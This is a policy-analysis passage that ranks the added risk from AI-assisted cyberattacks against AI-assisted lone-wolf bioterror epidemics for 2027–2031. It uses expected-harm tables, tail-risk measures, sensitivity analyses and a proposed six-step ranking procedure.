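The UK's National Risk Register plots the likelihood and impact of each risk's reasonable worst case on a grid. Righetti placed his epidemic scenario on a grid adapted from the register. AI's help moved it to a more worrying position by raising its probability from about 0.3% to 2.1% over two years, the period the register uses for malicious risks.

Keeping the two scores separate shows whether a risk ranks high for its likelihood or its severity. The weakest assumption is that one reasonable worst case, which excludes the extremes, can represent the whole risk. A single point on the grid is not enough to calculate expected harm.

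AI developers publish less than a coherent ranking requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none published severity or probability scores for its models of how harm might occur.

Some companies partly meet these requirements. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but doesn't rate particular attack scenarios. Nvidia multiplies likelihood, severity and "observability", but apparently doesn't apply the formula to scenarios either. OpenAI and xAI quantify harm in deaths and dollars but don't say what probability of that harm they would tolerate. An outsider therefore can't tell whether these companies would treat a 1-in-10 chance of severe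 harm differently from a 1-in-10,000 chance.

SaferAI, which also produced the cyber models, wrote the review, and the review's criteria favour the kind of quantified modelling that SaferAI does. Readers can accept its finding about what the policies leave out without agreeing with that approach. Companies may also have made unpublished internal estimates.

### A procedure for ranking

A comparison of the two channels could combine the strengths of these methods in six steps:

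1. **Fix the horizon, the scenarios and the scale of harm first.** Anyone who chooses them after seeing the results can choose the winner. The scenarios must not overlap, and both channels need the same scale.
2. **Estimate each risk with and without AI in attackers' hands.** The difference is what AI misuse adds.
3. **Estimate attempts, success and loss separately.** Evidence about one of these is often useless for another, as a laboratory trial is for intent.
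4. **Include defences and recovery.** These should cover what defenders do with AI, and how much of the loss is permanent.
5. **Give a range for every input and carry it through to the result.**
6. **Change one assumption at a time and record which changes reverse the order.**

The comparison below applies the procedure once, to the five years from 2027 to 2031. For cyber, it counts everyday cybercrime and one possible catastrophe, the attack on a major payments system that Lloyd's modelled. For biology, it counts only the lone-wolf epidemics Righetti considers. It values each death at $13.2 million, the official US figure.

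| Input | Central value | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI | $200 billion a year | $100 billion to $500 billion | Illustrative |
| Increase in cybercrime from AI | 50% | 10% to 100% | Centre from forecasts, range illustrative |
| Payments attack within five years, without AI | 4% | Not varied | Lloyd's, read as a five-year figure |
| Payments attack within five years, with AI | 8% | 4% to 16% | Illustrative |
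| Average loss from a payments attack | $3.5 trillion | Not varied | Lloyd's |
| Epidemic deaths without AI | 2,000 a year | 146 to 35,000 | Righetti's model |
| Epidemic deaths with AI | 14,000 a year | 1,200 to 305,000 | Righetti's model |
| Date when AI's biological help reaches attackers | Start of 2029 | Varied below | Illustrative |

The first row is loosely based on Murray and colleagues, who mention estimates of cybercrime damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 50% increase is roughly the gap between the Forecasting Research Institute's cybercrime forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress. The true increase from AI could be larger, because the slow scenario still includes some AI progress.

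With these inputs, AI adds $500 billion to everyday cybercrime over the five years. It also raises the chance of the payments attack by four percentage points, which adds $140 billion, for a total of $640 billion. In biology, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year for three years, or 36,000 deaths, equivalent to $475 billion. The totals are roughly $50 billion for cyber and $40 billion for biology if all the inputs are low, and $2.9 trillion and $11 trillion if they are all high.

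The cyber and biological estimates aren't fully comparable. The forecasts behind the cyber increase should already account for what defenders do, while Righetti assumed no new safeguards, which makes the biological risk look larger by comparison. But his model also leaves out terrorist groups, states and the economic cost of an epidemic, which makes the biological risk look smaller.

### Four lists instead of one

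| List | Cyber | Biology | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soonest: chance of a catastrophe worth at least $2.3 trillion by the end of 2031 | 8% | 3% | Cyber first |
| Greatest expected harm added by AI | $640 billion | $475 billion | No reliable order |
| Greatest tail harm: minimum loss in the worst 1 in 100 five-year periods | At most $18 trillion | $28 trillion | Biology first |
| Greatest benefit from acting now: harm avoided by starting this year's work on time instead of a year late | $26 billion | $145 billion | Biology first, if its defences take two years to build |

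Different decisions need different rankings. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and testing before release for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

### Which catastrophe comes first

AI-assisted cyberattacks have already begun, so which risk comes first is an open question only for catastrophes. The threshold of $2.3 trillion is the cost of the mildest payments attack in Lloyd's scenario, equivalent to about 174,000 deaths at the official value of a statistical life. Using Righetti's figures, the chance of a lone-wolf epidemic over the five years is about 3.4%. If the death tolls of these epidemics follow a log-normal curve, roughly nine in ten would pass the threshold.

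Cyber leads, but by far the most likely result is that neither catastrophe happens by the end of 2031, at about 89%. The order would also reverse if AI left the chance of the payments attack at 4% and AI's biological help were available from the start of 2027. The chance of the biological catastrophe would then be about 4.6%. Smaller cyber catastrophes are easier to imagine, so a lower threshold for catastrophe would probably strengthen cyber's lead.

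### Why expected harm gives no reliable order

The central figures put cyber ahead by about a third, which is tiny compared with the ranges. Several reasonable changes reverse the order:

| Change to one assumption | Cyber | Biology | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $640 billion | $475 billion | Cyber |
| Use averages in place of central values | $1.4 trillion | $2.0 trillion | Biology |
| AI raises cybercrime by 10% instead of 50% | $240 billion | $475 billion | Biology |
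| Biological help arrives in 2027 instead of 2029 | $640 billion | $790 billion | Biology |
| Lone wolves are one and a half times as likely to try | $640 billion | $710 billion | Biology |
| Use the reviewers' estimates in place of Righetti's | $640 billion | $240 billion | Cyber |
| Add strong safeguards against biological misuse | $640 billion | $40 billion | Cyber |
| Value each death at $100,000 | $640 billion | $4 billion | Cyber |

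The size of the biological risk is largely a guess, because it depends on the intentions of future attackers, which nobody can know. In Righetti's model, expected deaths from biological misuse rise in direct proportion to the share of people who would try it, so if that share were 35% higher, biology would overtake cyber. His estimates of that share span a factor of 100. Laboratory tests won't narrow that range much, though he thinks governments with access to private information may be able to.

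Some comparisons are still possible when intent is unknown. If AI makes ten times as many people capable of an attack and the share who would try stays the same, the number of capable people who would try also rises about tenfold. The unknown share is the same with and without AI, so it cancels out of the ratio. It doesn't cancel in a comparison between biology and cyber, because cybercriminals have different motives from biological attackers and leave far more evidence of those motives.

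Another objection is false precision, since a reader who sees "$475 billion" may trust it as much as an audited account. A report by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes experts' concern that uncertain biological data, differences between settings and the hands-on knowledge needed in laboratories make AI's uplift hard to measure.

Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers let experts pinpoint where they disagree, while words like "serious" don't. They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Both points seem right. The useful part of the comparison above is its list of changes that reverse the ranking. Someone who rejects every dollar figure in it can still learn that intent, timing and safeguards matter more than more precise cybercrime statistics.

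A ranking made without numbers still depends on assumptions. An official who ranks biological misuse above cyber misuse by instinct has also assumed something about intent, but nobody can see what the assumption is.

### How much the extremes should count

Biology is a more severe risk than cyber in the worst 1 in 100 five-year periods. The chance of an epidemic in a five-year period is about 3.4%, so those worst periods all contain one, and the smallest of these epidemics would kill about 2.1 million people. The most severe payments attack would cost $16 trillion, and everyday cybercrime would add less than $2 trillion.

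As with the invented channels A and B, the order reverses if the tail begins at the worst 1 in 20 instead. Biology's lead at 1 in 100 also depends on AI. Without AI's help, the chance of an epidemic over five years is only about 0.75%, and the tail would have to begin at about 1 in 130 for biology to count at all.

People also disagree about how much weight extreme outcomes deserve. Most of the sources that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Data can help settle whether such epidemics are possible, but whether to give them extra weight because a society might never recover from one is a question of values.

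An analyst shouldn't settle the second question for everyone by choosing a formula. It is better to publish the result with and without the extremes, and let the people responsible for the decision say which version they are using. The disagreement doesn't affect the ranking if biological misuse ranks first in both versions. If it ranks first only when the extremes are included, the analyst should state that as part of the result.

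### The benefit of acting now

This list compares defences, so a channel can come first because an effective defence against it is available. According to forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute, protecting AI models and requiring screening of DNA orders would remove about 92% of the yearly risk added by an advance in AI. Once attackers have AI's help, a year without these safeguards would result in about 11,000 expected deaths, or a cost of $145 billion.

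For cyber, if a programme to fix and replace vulnerable systems would remove a fifth of the harm AI adds (an illustrative fraction), delaying it by a year would cost about $26 billion.

The biological figure applies only if the safeguards take two years to put in place, because work would then have to start at once to be ready by 2029. If they take a year, work can start in 2028 without increasing the harm, and cyber ranks first. If AI begins to help with biological misuse before 2029, delay again increases the harm, even if the safeguards are quick to put in place. A full comparison would also divide the harm each programme avoids by the money spent on it.

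Some preparation is cheap enough to justify even if the danger turns out to be small. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for independent testers to have proper access to new models, since access now varies by developer, and companies often decide what testers may examine. In discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists, many participants were confident that meaningful risk reduction is achievable today, although they were unsure when or how the harm would come. Ranking risks by expected harm would miss such opportunities, because an uncertain risk can still have a good, inexpensive defence.

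### When one channel makes the other worse

A cyberattack on hospitals or public health laboratories could weaken the response to an epidemic. The resulting extra deaths would depend on both events, so they should be counted once, in a separate joint scenario.

This link is probably small for deliberate epidemics. In the comparison, lone-wolf epidemics cause an expected 46,000 deaths over the five years. If, for illustration, AI-assisted cyberattacks made every epidemic 1% deadlier, they would add 460 expected deaths, valued at about $6 billion.

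The link to natural pandemics may matter more. The estimates by Marani and colleagues imply 33,000 to 570,000 expected deaths a year from pandemics as severe as the 1918 influenza. A 1% increase over five years would add 1,650 to 28,500 expected deaths, valued at $22 billion to $376 billion. This counts as cyber harm because no biological attack is involved, and at the upper end it would increase AI's contribution to cyber harm by more than half.

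Cyber and biological risks are also linked because faster AI progress would probably raise both, so a high value for one makes a high value for the other more likely. An analyst who simulates them independently will produce many implausible combinations, such as AI that transforms biology but barely helps with hacking. It is better to sample a pace of AI progress first and then estimate both risks for that pace.

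### Partial orders and no ranking

A *partial order* ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. In Righetti's model, the lone-wolf epidemic with AI's help ranks above the same epidemic without it, because the harm is equal and the probability is higher. A payments attack with an 8% chance likewise ranks above the same attack with a 4% chance. These rankings hold however much weight someone gives to extreme outcomes or to a human life, but they don't establish whether the epidemic ranks above the payments attack.

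A partial order is the right result if one risk ranks higher on some measures and lower on others, as cyber and biology do in the four lists. The ranking would be complete if one risk were more likely to cause losses of every size, under every set of assumptions that informed people still hold. An analyst can also ask a narrower question, such as which risk is more likely to cost over $2 trillion by the end of 2031, which may have an answer even though the general question of which is worse does not.

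Cyber and biological misuse should not be ranked when an input, such as intent, is so uncertain that its range reverses the order and no available evidence favours one end, or when people disagree about the exchange rate between deaths and dollars. At $13.2 million per death, the two channels have similar expected harm, but at $100,000, cyber's is more than a hundred times greater. Someone who refuses to put a price on a life can still compare the channels by deaths alone and by money alone, and should report both results.

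A government that has to divide a budget between cyber and biological risks can't wait until they are ranked. It can begin with measures that are useful whichever risk ranks first, such as testing new models for both kinds of misuse, and then fund the research most likely to settle the ranking. A new trial of how much current models help people in the laboratory would be a good candidate, because it could show whether AI can already help with biological misuse.
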